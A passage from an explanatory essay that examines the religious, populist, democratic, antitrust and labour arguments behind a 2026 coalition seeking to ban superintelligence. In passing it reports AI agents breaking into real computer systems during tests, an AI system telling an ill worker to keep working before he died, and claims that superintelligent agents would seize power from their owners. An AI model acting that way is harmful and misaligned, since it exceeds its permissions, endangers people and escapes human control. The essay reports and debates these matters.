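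The encyclical contrasts two building projects from the Bible. At Babel, people build a tower to reach heaven and make a name for themselves. In the book of Nehemiah, the families of Jerusalem each rebuild a section of the city's ruined walls. According to Angelus News' *Silicon Valley’s Fr. Brendan McGuire tells LA priests to engage with AI*, Leo presents the choice as one between a power that "claims to dominate the heavens" and a people who work together. Both projects need engineers, so the comparison isn't an argument against technology. Leo has also written that innovation can be "a form of participation in the divine act of creation". Clarence-Smith's *The first American pope has emerged as one of the most lucid critics* presents this remark alongside Leo's criticism of investors.

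Pope Leo has asked for less than the Statement does. AP's *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* describes his encyclical as a call for robust regulation and a slowdown. On 28 September 2026, flying home from France, Leo told reporters that people should take experts' warnings about catastrophic risk seriously. President Trump had called such concerns a hoax. The pope added that he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night.

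### Domination

One religious argument against anyone building superintelligence starts from the principle that every person has a worth that forbids others to treat them merely as a means. Christians derive this principle from the belief that people are made in the image of God, and the philosopher Immanuel Kant derived it from reason alone. Whoever controlled a superintelligence would have power over everyone else that nobody could check, and if no one controlled it, the system itself would have that power. People without it would have their lives arranged for purposes they had no part in choosing, even if they lived comfortably.

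Leo's own remarks mostly concern existing AI. In August 2026 he told Catholic legislators that algorithms were creating a new form of domination, and warned that AI could become a tool of "economic colonialism" (Gioino, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*). He has also criticised "extremely rich people" who invest in AI while "totally ignoring the value of human beings" (quoted in Clarence-Smith's article). In *Antiqua et Nova* the Vatican had worried that a few companies could use AI to manipulate consciences and elections. It had also asked how people would keep control of systems that learn more and more independently, which is close to the scientists' concern.

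Brendan McGuire, a technology executive who became a priest, applies the same idea to AI development as a whole. According to Angelus News, he told priests in Los Angeles in September 2026 that "a handful of elites" were making decisions for all humanity, and he asked for a slowdown, transparency and a say for the public.

These complaints make it plausible that a superintelligence would concentrate power, since much weaker systems already seem to do so. But the argument depends on who would hold the power. Someone could accept every premise about human worth and conclude that a democratic government should own the technology, or that the law should break up the companies. To support a prohibition, a believer also has to hold that no institution could be trusted with a superintelligence, a political judgement that doesn't follow from the belief that humans are made in the image of God.

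### Replacement

A separate argument would apply even if power were spread evenly and everyone were well treated.

1. Making things, caring for people and deciding how to live together are part of what a human life is for, as well as ways of getting results.
2. Companies want to build superintelligence so that it can do all of this in people's place.
3. Taking these activities away from people wrongs them, even if the results improve and nobody suffers.
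4. Therefore nobody should build it.

On this argument, something would be wrong with a nursing home run entirely by machines, even if they never got tired or impatient, the residents lived longer, and every survey found them content, because no person would be looking after them. The Vatican holds that AI can simulate empathy but never feel it, and warns that people who replace God and neighbour with technology will end up with "a lifeless image". The phrase alludes to a psalm about the Israelites who worshipped a metal calf.

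Many people in the coalition make the argument from human dignity without appealing to God. The preamble of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* condemns a "race to replace" people as "creators, counselors, caregivers and companions", and then in most jobs and decisions. When Prince Harry signed the Statement, he said that AI should "serve humanity, not replace it", and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, said that the pursuit of superintelligence threatened "the very foundations of our common humanity" (both in Hardin). The AFL-CIO Tech Institute applies the idea to employment, calling work an essential element of human dignity.

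The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave a secular basis for this loyalty to human beings in his essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006), though he wasn't writing about AI. He imagined aliens wiser and kinder than people who conclude, after fair consideration, that the world would be better without humans running it, or perhaps without humans at all. Williams didn't think a person who resisted them would be making a mistake. In his view, people may side with humanity because they belong to it, without first proving that it is the best thing in the universe. A secular member of the coalition can use the same argument to oppose a superintelligence, even one that would write better novels and make better laws.

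The second premise has some support in the companies' own words. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined its goal, artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Even if a company builds such a system to help people, customers will often use it instead of a person.

The third premise is more doubtful. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since 1997, and people still play chess. Perhaps they would also go on writing novels and raising children. A defender can answer that nobody depends on the result of a chess game. A hospital that kept human surgeons after machines had become safer would be letting patients die so that surgeons could feel useful. Most people would think that wrong, which makes replacement in such cases look more like a duty than an injury.

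In care work, the presence of another person is often part of what the patient needs. But some people would rather have a machine than a stranger help them wash, and it is hard to say who has wronged them if they get one. The dignity argument seems strongest for friendship, parenthood and government, and weakest for reading X-rays.

This argument is also not very specific to superintelligence. A companion chatbot far below human ability can take a friend's place, while a superintelligence used only to prove theorems might replace only mathematicians. Someone moved by this argument has reason to restrict uses of AI at any level of ability. They support a ban on superintelligence because a system that can do everything would threaten every human role at once.

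### The quarrel with transhumanism

The Declaration also objects, in its preamble, to an "influential fringe" who advocate "altering or replacing humanity itself". Transhumanists believe people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and poor memory. Some technologists go further and would welcome machines as humanity's successors. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, argued in his 2023 talk *AI Succession* that the handover to AI is inevitable and people shouldn't fear it.

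Many religious opponents of superintelligence think that altering humanity and replacing it come from the same error, which is to treat human nature as unfinished and open to revision. People who fear extinction often disagree. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, is a transhumanist who has argued that if it is good to save a child's life, it is also good to cure ageing. He and these religious opponents can both oppose letting machines replace humanity, but they would still disagree about whether people should live for a thousand years.

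It is unclear how far transhumanism guides the AI companies. In *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think* (2026), the Catholic theologian Charles Camosy argues that it has a foothold in Silicon Valley but that many people at the laboratories share the Church's view of the human being. If he is right, the pressure to replace people comes mainly from competition and profit, and would continue even if the transhumanists left.

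### What religious leaders have asked for

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI, signed the Statement without adding a comment to the launch release. A better guide to his position is an appeal to Leo XIV and world leaders, issued in Rome on 12 September 2025, 40 days before the Statement. He was scientific coordinator of the group that drafted it, which included Hinton, Russell and Tegmark. *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (Benanti, Bengio, Belisario and colleagues, 2025) urges governments not to allow superintelligence without broad scientific consensus that "it can be done safely and controllably" and clear public consent. The Statement's demand is almost the same, but it uses "will" where the appeal, like the later Declaration, uses "can".

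The appeal makes both dignity arguments. It says that governments and companies must never use AI for domination, and that AI must not make humanity "redundant, disenfranchised, or replaceable". But the two conditions for allowing superintelligence cover only safety and consent, so a safe and popular system could meet them and still make people redundant.

The two best-known evangelical signers differ in tone. Johnnie Moore called superintelligence immoral as well as dangerous but didn't explain whether it would be immoral in itself or because it is dangerous. He also wants powerful AI tools developed "rapidly" to cure diseases. Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, objected to a race "without clear and morally informed parameters" and to machines that people cannot control (both in Hardin). His wording doesn't rule out superintelligence under the right rules.

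Salvatore Cordileone, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, is openly undecided about how AI development should proceed. He spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, which the Future of Life Institute held in Washington on 15 September 2026. Senators from both parties were also on the programme, according to Scripps News. Until about a week earlier, he had thought that development should continue, perhaps more slowly and with some barriers. InfoVaticana's *Todavía estoy tratando de descifrar cuál es el enfoque correcto* (2026) recounts that reports of AI agents breaking into real computer systems during tests unsettled him, and that he said he was still working out the right approach. He wants every country to agree on limits, but he fears that China would gain if the United States slowed down alone. He was much firmer about children, arguing on a panel with Kim that God made people for communion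 and that children should stay away from chatbots while they are learning to form relationships.

The United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) has concentrated on regulation and on talking to AI companies. None of the headings in its *10 Essential Steps for Keeping Artificial Intelligence at the Service of Humanity* mentions superintelligence. Oscar Cantú, the bishop of San Jose, leads the conference's new task force on AI. He described its work in The Pillar's *‘We operate with principles’* as dialogue with AI labs, education within the Church, and support for laws on issues such as child safety, privacy and deepfakes.

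The Church has meanwhile built close contacts with the industry. Leo launched his encyclical beside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and McGuire helped shape the document that governs how Anthropic's Claude model should behave. A church that hopes to influence developers has something to lose by demanding that they stop. It may also learn things from them that outsiders don't know.

Religious leaders outside Christianity have said much less about superintelligence in particular, at least among the coalition's prominent names. Parts of the Christian view of human beings would be familiar to them. Jews share the Genesis text that says God made people in his image, and Muslims find in the Qur'an that God made human beings stewards of the earth. Buddhists don't believe in a creator, so they would need a different starting point. *Pope asks world's religions to push for ethical AI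 development* (McLellan, 2024) reports that in July 2024 Francis asked representatives of the world's religions, meeting in Hiroshima, to unite in defence of human dignity. Leaders of several Asian religions signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics there. It asks for transparency and impartiality, among other things, and Microsoft and IBM had accepted it four years earlier. Agreement across religions that AI should respect dignity is therefore poor evidence that they would support a ban.

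### Why a cleverer machine would matter

The most difficult objection uses the believers' own premise. If human worth doesn't depend on intelligence, a more intelligent machine can't reduce it. A child isn't worth less because her teacher knows more, and the Vatican holds that dignity stays intact in all circumstances. The Church has therefore ruled out an obvious reason to fear a superintelligence, which is that people would matter less if they were no longer the cleverest beings on earth.

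Nick Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) made a similar point about enhanced humans. It argued that dignity isn't in limited supply, so people can recognise it in a new kind of being without taking any from those who already have it.

The usual reply separates the worth that people have from the way others treat them. Slaves never lost their dignity, which is why slavery was wrong. In the same way, a superintelligence couldn't make anyone worth less, but it could lead institutions to act as if people were worth nothing. The Vatican calls the mistake behind this functionalism, which means valuing people for the work they can do. Once a machine did every task better, an employer or health service that thought this way would have no reason to train a young person or consult an experienced one, and it might question paying for the care of somebody who will never work again. Leo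 seems to have such things in mind when he writes in *Magnifica Humanitas* of "new forms of dehumanization", in a passage that the USCCB leaflet quotes. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) also reports that a speaker at the launch said human beings "always transcend the sum of their achievements".

If machines did all the useful work, people might find it easier to value each other for reasons other than usefulness, because usefulness would no longer distinguish one person from another. Parents already love babies who produce nothing. Nobody has lived in such a world, so this prediction and the gloomier one, that people would be valued less, are both guesses. The gloomier one seems more likely to come true in institutions that have to justify their costs than in families.

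The reply succeeds, but it makes the threat to dignity depend on what institutions would probably do with superintelligence, and laws could restrain those institutions directly, for example by giving everyone a right to a human judge. The reply doesn't support the replacement argument, though it strictly doesn't have to, because defenders of that argument can hold that people have a calling to create, care and decide without claiming that human worth would shrink. A reader who doesn't believe in such a calling, religious or secular, has little reason to accept the replacement argument.

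### The clause against AI personhood

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* forbids legal personhood for AI systems and says nobody should design them "such that they deserve personhood". A legal person, which can be a company as well as a human being, can own property, make contracts and go to court. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", largely to settle who would pay for damage they caused. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against personhood for AI.

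Most of the coalition's other motives give only weak reasons for the clause. A superintelligence could kill everyone without having any legal rights, although a right not to be switched off would make it harder to control. An employer can replace a worker with a machine that the law treats as equipment. People who worry that companies will blame their AI systems to escape liability have more reason to want the clause, but the Declaration has a separate clause about that.

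The clause makes most sense to people who think persons are a special kind of being that doesn't include machines. The Vatican calls AI "a tool, not a person" and holds that only humans are moral agents. Benanti and colleagues wanted AI systems to remain "legal objects, never subjects". In 2019 the Southern Baptist Convention's public policy arm published an evangelical statement of principles on AI, whose signers rejected ascribing human worth or moral agency to technology.

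A Catholic signer and a secular one may still understand the clause differently. If no machine can think, as the Vatican believes, then no machine could deserve personhood, and the rule about design forbids something impossible. The rule has a practical purpose for someone who suspects that machines might one day be conscious. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, proposes a related rule that developers should avoid building systems whose moral status is unclear. But Schwitzgebel and Garza would give rights to a machine that clearly deserved them. If a developer broke the Declaration's rule and built such a machine, the ban on legal personhood would deny it something it deserved.

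That would trouble the secular signer but probably not the Catholic, so they may agree only until someone builds a machine that could seriously be considered a person. A superintelligence without any inner life would not raise this problem, and its developer could comply with the whole clause.

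## The argument from self-government and national sovereignty

Many people in the coalition object mainly to who would own a superintelligence. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders both call the heads of the big technology companies "oligarchs", but Bannon thinks private companies and foreign rivals are taking power that belongs to the nation. Sanders thinks the public should decide on a change this large and has not been asked. Public Citizen, the consumer group Ralph Nader founded in 1971, objects more generally that a few corporations have too much power over everyone else.

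The remedies differ too. National control of the technology would answer Bannon's objection and public consent would answer Sanders's, while Public Citizen's complaint calls for breaking up the power of the largest firms.

### Bannon and national control

Bannon was attacking "oligarchs" before the Statement existed. When Trump's second inauguration moved indoors because of the cold, he guessed that the real purpose was to protect the technology billionaires seated behind the president (Inskeep, 2025, *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win*). Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025) reports that by June 2025 he was saying that irresponsible people were building AI for eternal life, money and power, and that "It must be stopped". In an interview for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026), he reduced the issue to the question "Who controls the country?"

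His argument runs roughly like this.

1. A nation should set its own direction, through a government that its citizens elect.
2. Whoever controlled a superintelligence would have more power than that government.
3. The people likeliest to control one are a few American executives or the Chinese Communist Party.
4. Therefore the United States must not let either of them build it on their own terms.

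Bannon does not oppose AI itself. "We're not doomers," he told the Pro-Human Assembly in September 2026, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Scripps News reported that in the same speech he said AI "could be a great technology" but that AI executives would not get "carte blanche". NPR's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026) describes an interview that week in which he wanted regulation but no halt to American development. He would cut China off from American technology and expel Chinese nationals from American AI companies, which he thinks would give the US government time to write rules. Sanders wants a treaty with China instead.

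Bannon wants fairly strict rules. In May 2026 he and more than 60 other Trump allies signed a letter organised by Humans First, a conservative group. They asked for mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful systems before release (Axios, *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*, 2026). They had in mind systems that could help someone design a bioweapon or break into critical infrastructure, and they objected to "unelected elites" experimenting on the public.

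This is a weaker demand than the one in the Statement, which Bannon also signed. A regulator with the power to approve systems could refuse to approve any superintelligence, but the sovereignty argument is no reason to refuse one that the American government controlled. Bannon has another objection, which would also apply to a government laboratory. He told Blaze Media that people who build such machines are usurping the work of the Holy Spirit.

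He suggested to NPR that the regulator might resemble the Atomic Energy Commission. Congress created that agency in 1946 to move nuclear technology from military to civilian control and keep it out of private hands. The commission owned the country's fissile material, but it also built the hydrogen bomb. Congress abolished it in 1974, partly because critics said it could not both promote and regulate nuclear power. The commission shows that a nation can control a dangerous technology while developing it as fast as possible.

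### "A moat, a cartel"

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of more powerful models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him. Bannon was suspicious and told the Assembly that the companies were using a crisis to create "a moat, a cartel", and that they wanted to "socialize all the risk" while keeping the profits, according to Scripps News. In business, a moat is anything that keeps competitors out, and a cartel is a group of competitors who agree not to compete, usually by limiting what they produce.

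Even good safety rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors. Suppose, with invented figures, that a compulsory review costs $100 million for each model. A company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.2% of its revenue on the review, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million could not afford it. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation for reasons like this.

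The charge is plausible, but Bannon has mostly argued that the companies would benefit, which doesn't prove that they have such a plan. The industry's political spending also complicates the charge. Sanders claims in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* that the AI industry has spent more than $185 million to make sure the government does nothing. Companies that want regulation to protect them from competitors would not normally pay to prevent it. Perhaps companies differ in what they want, or some oppose rules until they can help write them.

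Jon Stokes, the technologist who interviewed Bannon for Blaze Media, also accuses the leading laboratories of seeking regulatory capture. Stokes doesn't believe in superintelligence, and he wants AI to spread as widely as possible. Bannon thinks the danger is real and that the companies first covered it up and then exploited it. Both men distrust the laboratories, but Bannon wants strict government approval, which is almost the reverse of what Stokes wants.

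A ban on superintelligence would probably do little to protect the leading companies from competition. Licensing protects them because newcomers can't afford a licence, whereas a flat ban would stop the leaders at a fixed point and let smaller companies catch up. The leaders would save the money they now spend racing each other but gradually lose their advantage. A pause that froze every company where it stood would protect them better, and so would a private agreement among the leaders to slow down. Bannon's own proposal, government approval for powerful models, is more vulnerable to his charge than the Statement is.

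*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* addresses both halves of his complaint, saying that AI companies must not have "undue influence over rules that govern them" and should get neither bailouts nor exemptions from oversight. It does not say how much influence is undue, although regulators need technical knowledge and much of that knowledge is inside the companies.

### Sanders and the missing vote

Sanders bases his argument on consent. NPR reported that he told the Assembly the public had had "virtually no input" into the AI revolution, despite living in "a so-called democracy".

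1. People are entitled to a say in decisions that would transform their lives and that they could not later reverse.
2. Superintelligence would transform everyone's life, as the companies themselves predict.
3. The companies are trying to build it without asking.
4. Therefore they must stop unless the public agrees.

Altman once seemed to accept something like this argument. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* recalls that in 2016 he said OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a governance board. He said that if he weren't involved, he would wonder why these people got to decide what happened to him. OpenAI never held the elections. The essay calls the companies' conduct "a form of tyranny" because they promise that democracy will flourish after superintelligence arrives but won't let anyone vote on whether to build it. A related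 reason, given by a signer of the Statement in *The Perpetual Technological Cage*, is that without a global consensus everybody would share the risks but not the benefits.

Some populist conservatives make the same complaint. Joe Allen, a former editor on Bannon's podcast *War Room* who wrote *Dark Aeon* (2023), a book against transhumanism, debated the investor Joe Lonsdale in Dallas in September 2026. Allen said that people like him had to live with decisions made by billionaires, and that "we were not consulted" (Smith, *AI loses a Dallas debate*, 2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, argued at a conservative conference that the republic rests on the worth and liberty of the "common man", and that AI threatens him (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5*, 2025). Rachel Bovard, who also spoke there, told Blaze Media that she did not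 want the investor Peter Thiel to lead her coalition because he doesn't share her values. But she also wants America to stay ahead in AI and warned conservatives against a "Luddite crouch".

On the left, the complaint about consent is part of an older argument about oligarchy, in which very rich people spend money on politics, politicians protect their businesses, and the businesses make their owners richer. In *What We Need to Ask Ourselves About AI* (2026), Senator Sanders asks whether democracy can survive when a few multibillionaires have unprecedented influence over economic and political life. On this view, AI would make the cycle worse because its owners could also watch people's calls, messages and movements. In *The Nation Is Siding With Humanity* (2026), Katrina vanden Heuvel and John Nichols frame the choice as between billionaires and "citizens and elected representatives".

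A sceptic can point out that nobody voted on electricity, the car or the internet. Societies generally let people invent things and make laws about the results afterwards. Sanders could answer that those technologies spread over decades, which left people time to change course, and that their inventors did not predict that the technologies might end human control of the planet. This answer only works if superintelligence would be as powerful as the companies say. Someone who thinks the companies are exaggerating has less reason to demand a vote beforehand.

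US elections also complicate this argument. Voters chose a president who rejects new limits on AI and a Congress that has passed no ban. Sanders would reply that the industry's money has distorted the result. He may be right, but he still needs a test for genuine consent that doesn't depend on whether he agrees with the outcome. The Declaration offers part of one by requiring "democratic support" for decisions about AI's role in transforming work, society and civic life, and ruling out "unilateral corporate or government decree". It doesn't say whether a law, an election or a referendum would be enough.

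Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently, so lack of consent can't be their only objection, because a ban based on that alone should end once the public agreed. In the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, both men also say that nobody could control such a system. A majority vote would not make it any easier to control. Casar complained that the most advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck", and asked Congress to ban systems too powerful to control.

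### Public Citizen, Nader and corporate power

In written testimony to a House committee in December 2025, J.B. Branch of Public Citizen said the only real question was whether AI would serve the public or "a narrow set of powerful corporate actors" (Branch 2025). A few months earlier, in *Trump Administration's Reckless AI Agenda*, Beller, Branch and colleagues had criticised the administration for putting corporate profits above public safety.

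Nader signed the Declaration, but the launch release doesn't quote him. His general view of corporate power appears in his response to a 1971 memorandum by Lewis Powell, a lawyer who soon became a Supreme Court justice. Powell urged American business to organise politically and named Nader as perhaps its most effective opponent. In *Ralph Nader’s Response to the Powell Memorandum of August 23, 1971*, Nader (2025) describes the memorandum as a plan to make people subordinate to corporations.

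The argument from market power has two premises: no private company should be so powerful that customers, workers and governments have no real alternative to it, and advanced AI tends to create such companies. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* gives the main reason, which is that developers have improved AI largely by using more computing power and data, and the biggest technology companies already control a disproportionate share of both.

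Antitrust lawyers have remedies for AI monopolies that don't involve stopping AI. Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Demands a People’s AI Action Plan* proposes blocking mergers, undoing exclusive partnerships and imposing structural separation, which might bar a company that rents out computing power from selling AI models that compete with its customers' models. Some opponents of monopoly also want developers to publish their weights. The Declaration condemns AI monopolies because they "concentrate power, stifle innovation, and imperil entrepreneurship". Someone who worries about innovation and entrepreneurship would usually want more companies to build advanced AI.

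A ban on superintelligence would also leave today's dominant companies dominant. The best reason for an opponent of monopoly to support a ban is that superintelligence could make a monopoly permanent. A company that owned it could enter every other industry and outperform the companies already there, and might then have enough influence to stop governments from breaking it up. But in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho explores the unlikely but serious possibility that even AI no more capable than people could concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions. Public Citizen may therefore have reason to act long before anyone comes close to building superintelligence.

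### Who would be satisfied if somebody else owned it

To see how far these complaints depend on today's companies, suppose that either the US government or many small American firms build a superintelligence, and that people can keep it under control.

| What people want | The US government builds it | Many small firms own it |
|---|---|---|
| National control | Yes, for Americans | Only if the government can direct the firms |
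| Democratic consent | Only if the public agrees and can change its mind | Only if the public agrees and can change its mind |
| Dispersed ownership | No, though no company has a monopoly | Yes, as long as the firms stay small and independent |

A superintelligence controlled by the US government would meet most of Bannon's concerns about sovereignty, but it would not protect the sovereignty of France or Brazil. If every nation has a right to govern itself, no nation should build a system that could dominate the rest. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, reaches a similar conclusion in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), arguing that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. A nationalist who cares only about American sovereignty can reject the argument about other countries, but he would still have to trust every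 future president with the system.

A government-owned project could also go ahead without public consent. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman approved the work three months later, after an almost entirely secret debate. Elected officials controlled the project, but voters had no say in it. With superintelligence, the public might also lose the power to reverse the government's decision. Governments depend on citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which gives citizens some influence. Amodei, whom Stokes quotes, has said that democracy is "premised on the average person having leverage through creating economic value". A government with a superintelligence might not need its citizens' work or approval. The Declaration's clause against irreversibly limiting people's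 agency over their future would apply to a state as much as to a company.

But some people on the left would prefer public ownership to a ban. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that should not be in the hands of oligarchs. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose turning the two companies into national laboratories if they fail in the financial markets.

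Bernie Sanders's bill for a public wealth fund would give the public partial control over AI. The fund would hold half the stock of the largest AI companies, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Seven commissioners, chosen by the president from a bipartisan list and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could block harmful decisions. The stock would be worth about $7 trillion, and a 5% dividend would come to $350 billion a year, or roughly $1,000 for each American. Sanders said the public needed to be able to slow AI down, but the bill would also pay people more when AI companies did well. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) objects that public ownership entangles corporate profit with the public interest. Voters who relied on the dividend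 might become less willing to support a ban.

If many small firms owned superintelligence, Public Citizen would have much less to object to. Sanders would still object, because a thousand companies acting without the public's consent are no more democratic than five. Bannon might worry that foreign governments could buy or steal the technology from firms too small to protect it. The arrangement also might not last. If spending more on computing still produced better systems, the firms with more money would pull ahead and buy the others.

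Anthony Aguirre, chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, rejects the assumption behind both cases. He argues in *Control Inversion* that superintelligent agents would "absorb power, not grant it". Hardin (2026) includes this claim with the launch release in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*. If Aguirre is right, neither the government nor the small firms would really own the system. But then the scientists' argument about control supports the ban, and it hardly matters who the owner is.

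### The power needed to stop it

Dean Ball's worry about a global enforcer also applies, on a smaller scale, to a national one. The agency that Sanders and Casar propose would have cabinet rank, monitor advanced AI throughout its life cycle, and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be forcibly dissolved under a "corporate death penalty". To someone who fears concentrated power, this looks like moving power from AI companies to the federal government.

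Populist conservatives feel this difficulty most. As a White House adviser in 2017, Bannon promised the "deconstruction of the administrative state", and he now wants a new regulator. Allen acknowledged the tension in Dallas, joking that the only solution was "big daddy gummint". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that nationalising AI would lead to political favouritism, regulatory capture and eventually a regulated monopoly.

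Supporters of a ban can answer that a power to forbid is much smaller than a power to use. A drug regulator that keeps a medicine off the market doesn't gain the ability to use it as a weapon, and an agency that stopped every laboratory from building superintelligence would not have superintelligence itself. Citizens can also take an agency to court or elect people who will abolish it, but they can't vote out the chief executive of a private company.

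For this answer to work, the ban must bind the government too. Under Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, "no person or entity" may build superintelligence, but American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government unless the law indicates otherwise. Congress would have to make clear that the ban covers the Pentagon and the national laboratories. Otherwise the ban could give the state the monopoly that the objectors fear.

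The form of the rule also matters, because officials need discretion to favour one company over another. An official who can approve one company and refuse another can trade approval for favours. A flat ban would leave little room for this. Bannon's approval system would leave much more, especially since he wants the president to set it up by executive action, without waiting for Congress. A conditional prohibition would also leave room for it once somebody had to decide whether the conditions had been met, and the companies would have an enormous financial interest in that decision.

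## The argument from jobs and the value of work

When the Declaration came out in March 2026, Max Tegmark said that the AI companies openly want to build superintelligence, "which, by definition, can replace every human job" (AFP, carried by TAG24 as *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*). If he is right, preventing superintelligence protects every kind of work.

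The definition of superintelligence covers cognitive tasks, so it doesn't by itself establish that superintelligence would replace all workers. Roofers and nurses also work with their hands, and replacing them would take good robots as well, which a superintelligence could presumably help design. Some customers would still prefer a human barber or violinist.

The principle of comparative advantage gives economists another reason for doubt. A person can be worse than a machine at everything and still find a job, because the machine's time is limited and its owner will use it where it earns most. This is why a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs one. But the principle doesn't guarantee a living wage. In a hypothetical case where a system costs $2 an hour to run and does ten times as much per hour as a person, it can do the person's hour of work for 20 cents, so an employer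 who can rent the system has no reason to pay the person more. The wage would be higher if computing power stayed scarce and expensive, but companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to make it plentiful. Tegmark's claim therefore holds in a weaker form, that superintelligence might leave people with work that pays too little to live on.

### Income, bargaining power and the work itself

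Someone who loses a job to a machine can lose three things, and a ban on superintelligence would be a better remedy for some of them than for others.

The most obvious thing people would lose with their jobs is income. In December 2025 Sanders asked on CNN how people without jobs would "get an income to feed their families", as Bowden reported in *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*. A government can replace income without stopping AI, by taxing the companies that profit and paying everyone else. But to match a wage, the payments would have to be far larger than the dividend from Sanders's proposed wealth fund, which would be about $1,000 a year for each American.

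Workers can also lose bargaining power if an employer can credibly threaten to automate, long before they lose their jobs. The usual remedies, stronger unions and a say in how companies use technology, depend on employers needing workers. In September 2026 the Pro-Human Assembly launched a "freeze AI" campaign with a national walkout on 20 October, according to World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026), which is hostile to the event. A walkout puts pressure on an employer only if the work stops. If superintelligence could do all the work, the right to strike would give workers very little leverage, and no labour law could restore it. This gives unions a better reason to support a ban than the loss of income does.

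The third loss is what people get from work besides pay. Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog's *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)* (2016) lists four of these benefits: excellence at something, a contribution to society, community and recognition. Cash payments don't supply any of them. At the Assembly, the Republican congressman Chip Roy said that "the dignity of work matters" and that God gave people dominion over the planet, a version of the religious teaching that work is part of the human calling. The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026) reports his speech and a proposal from Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates that society should agree to keep some jobs for "humans only". Gates's proposal would preserve some of the benefits of working even if superintelligence existed, but people in reserved jobs would know that a machine could do their work better.

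Some people doubt that this loss would be serious. Elon Musk has said that probably nobody will have a job, and that anyone who wants one can have it as "kind of like a hobby". The philosopher John Danaher argued in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that most jobs are bad for the people who do them and that society should welcome their end. The best-known evidence that losing work does harm is *Marienthal* (1933), a study by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel of an Austrian village after its factory closed. The villagers had far more free time, but library loans fell by about half, even though the library had stopped charging. They were also poor and lived in a society that expected them to work, so they may be a bad guide to a rich society in which nobody has a job.

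### The AFL-CIO Tech Institute's supplement

The AFL-CIO Tech Institute attached its own statement to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. In it, the Institute supports the "spirit" of the principles but refuses to treat AI adoption as inevitable, and it stresses the technology's limits. It then lists eight labour policies, none of which is a ban on superintelligence.

Unions describe AI as fallible and its use as somebody's choice, which fits awkwardly with Tegmark's argument that machines may soon be able to do every job. They have a practical reason for describing it this way. A union that publicly agreed with Tegmark would weaken its position in the next pay negotiation, because the employer could answer that replacements were on the way. Unions may also be right about the systems their members work with.

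The supplement is consistent with what the AFL-CIO has said elsewhere. The federation launched a "worker-centered" AI agenda in October 2025, a week before the Statement, on behalf of unions with nearly 15 million members, as Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025) reports. Ed Wytkind, then the Tech Institute's interim director, said in the AFL-CIO's release that technological progress and human dignity "can and should advance together". Liz Shuler, its president, describes labour as "anti-greed" and "not anti-technology", and wants AI to "augment" workers.

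Her examples come from software already in use. In a speech covered by Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026), she described monitoring systems that penalise workers for time "off task". She said that an AI system told a worker who reported feeling ill to keep working or risk dismissal, and that the worker died. In the federation's survey of more than 1,200 workers, 95% wanted a human to make decisions about hiring, firing and pay. Scientists who speak of the "existential risks" of AI usually mean extinction, but when state labour leaders used the phrase at the California capitol, the AFL-CIO's account shows that they meant threats to livelihoods, safety, privacy and civil rights.

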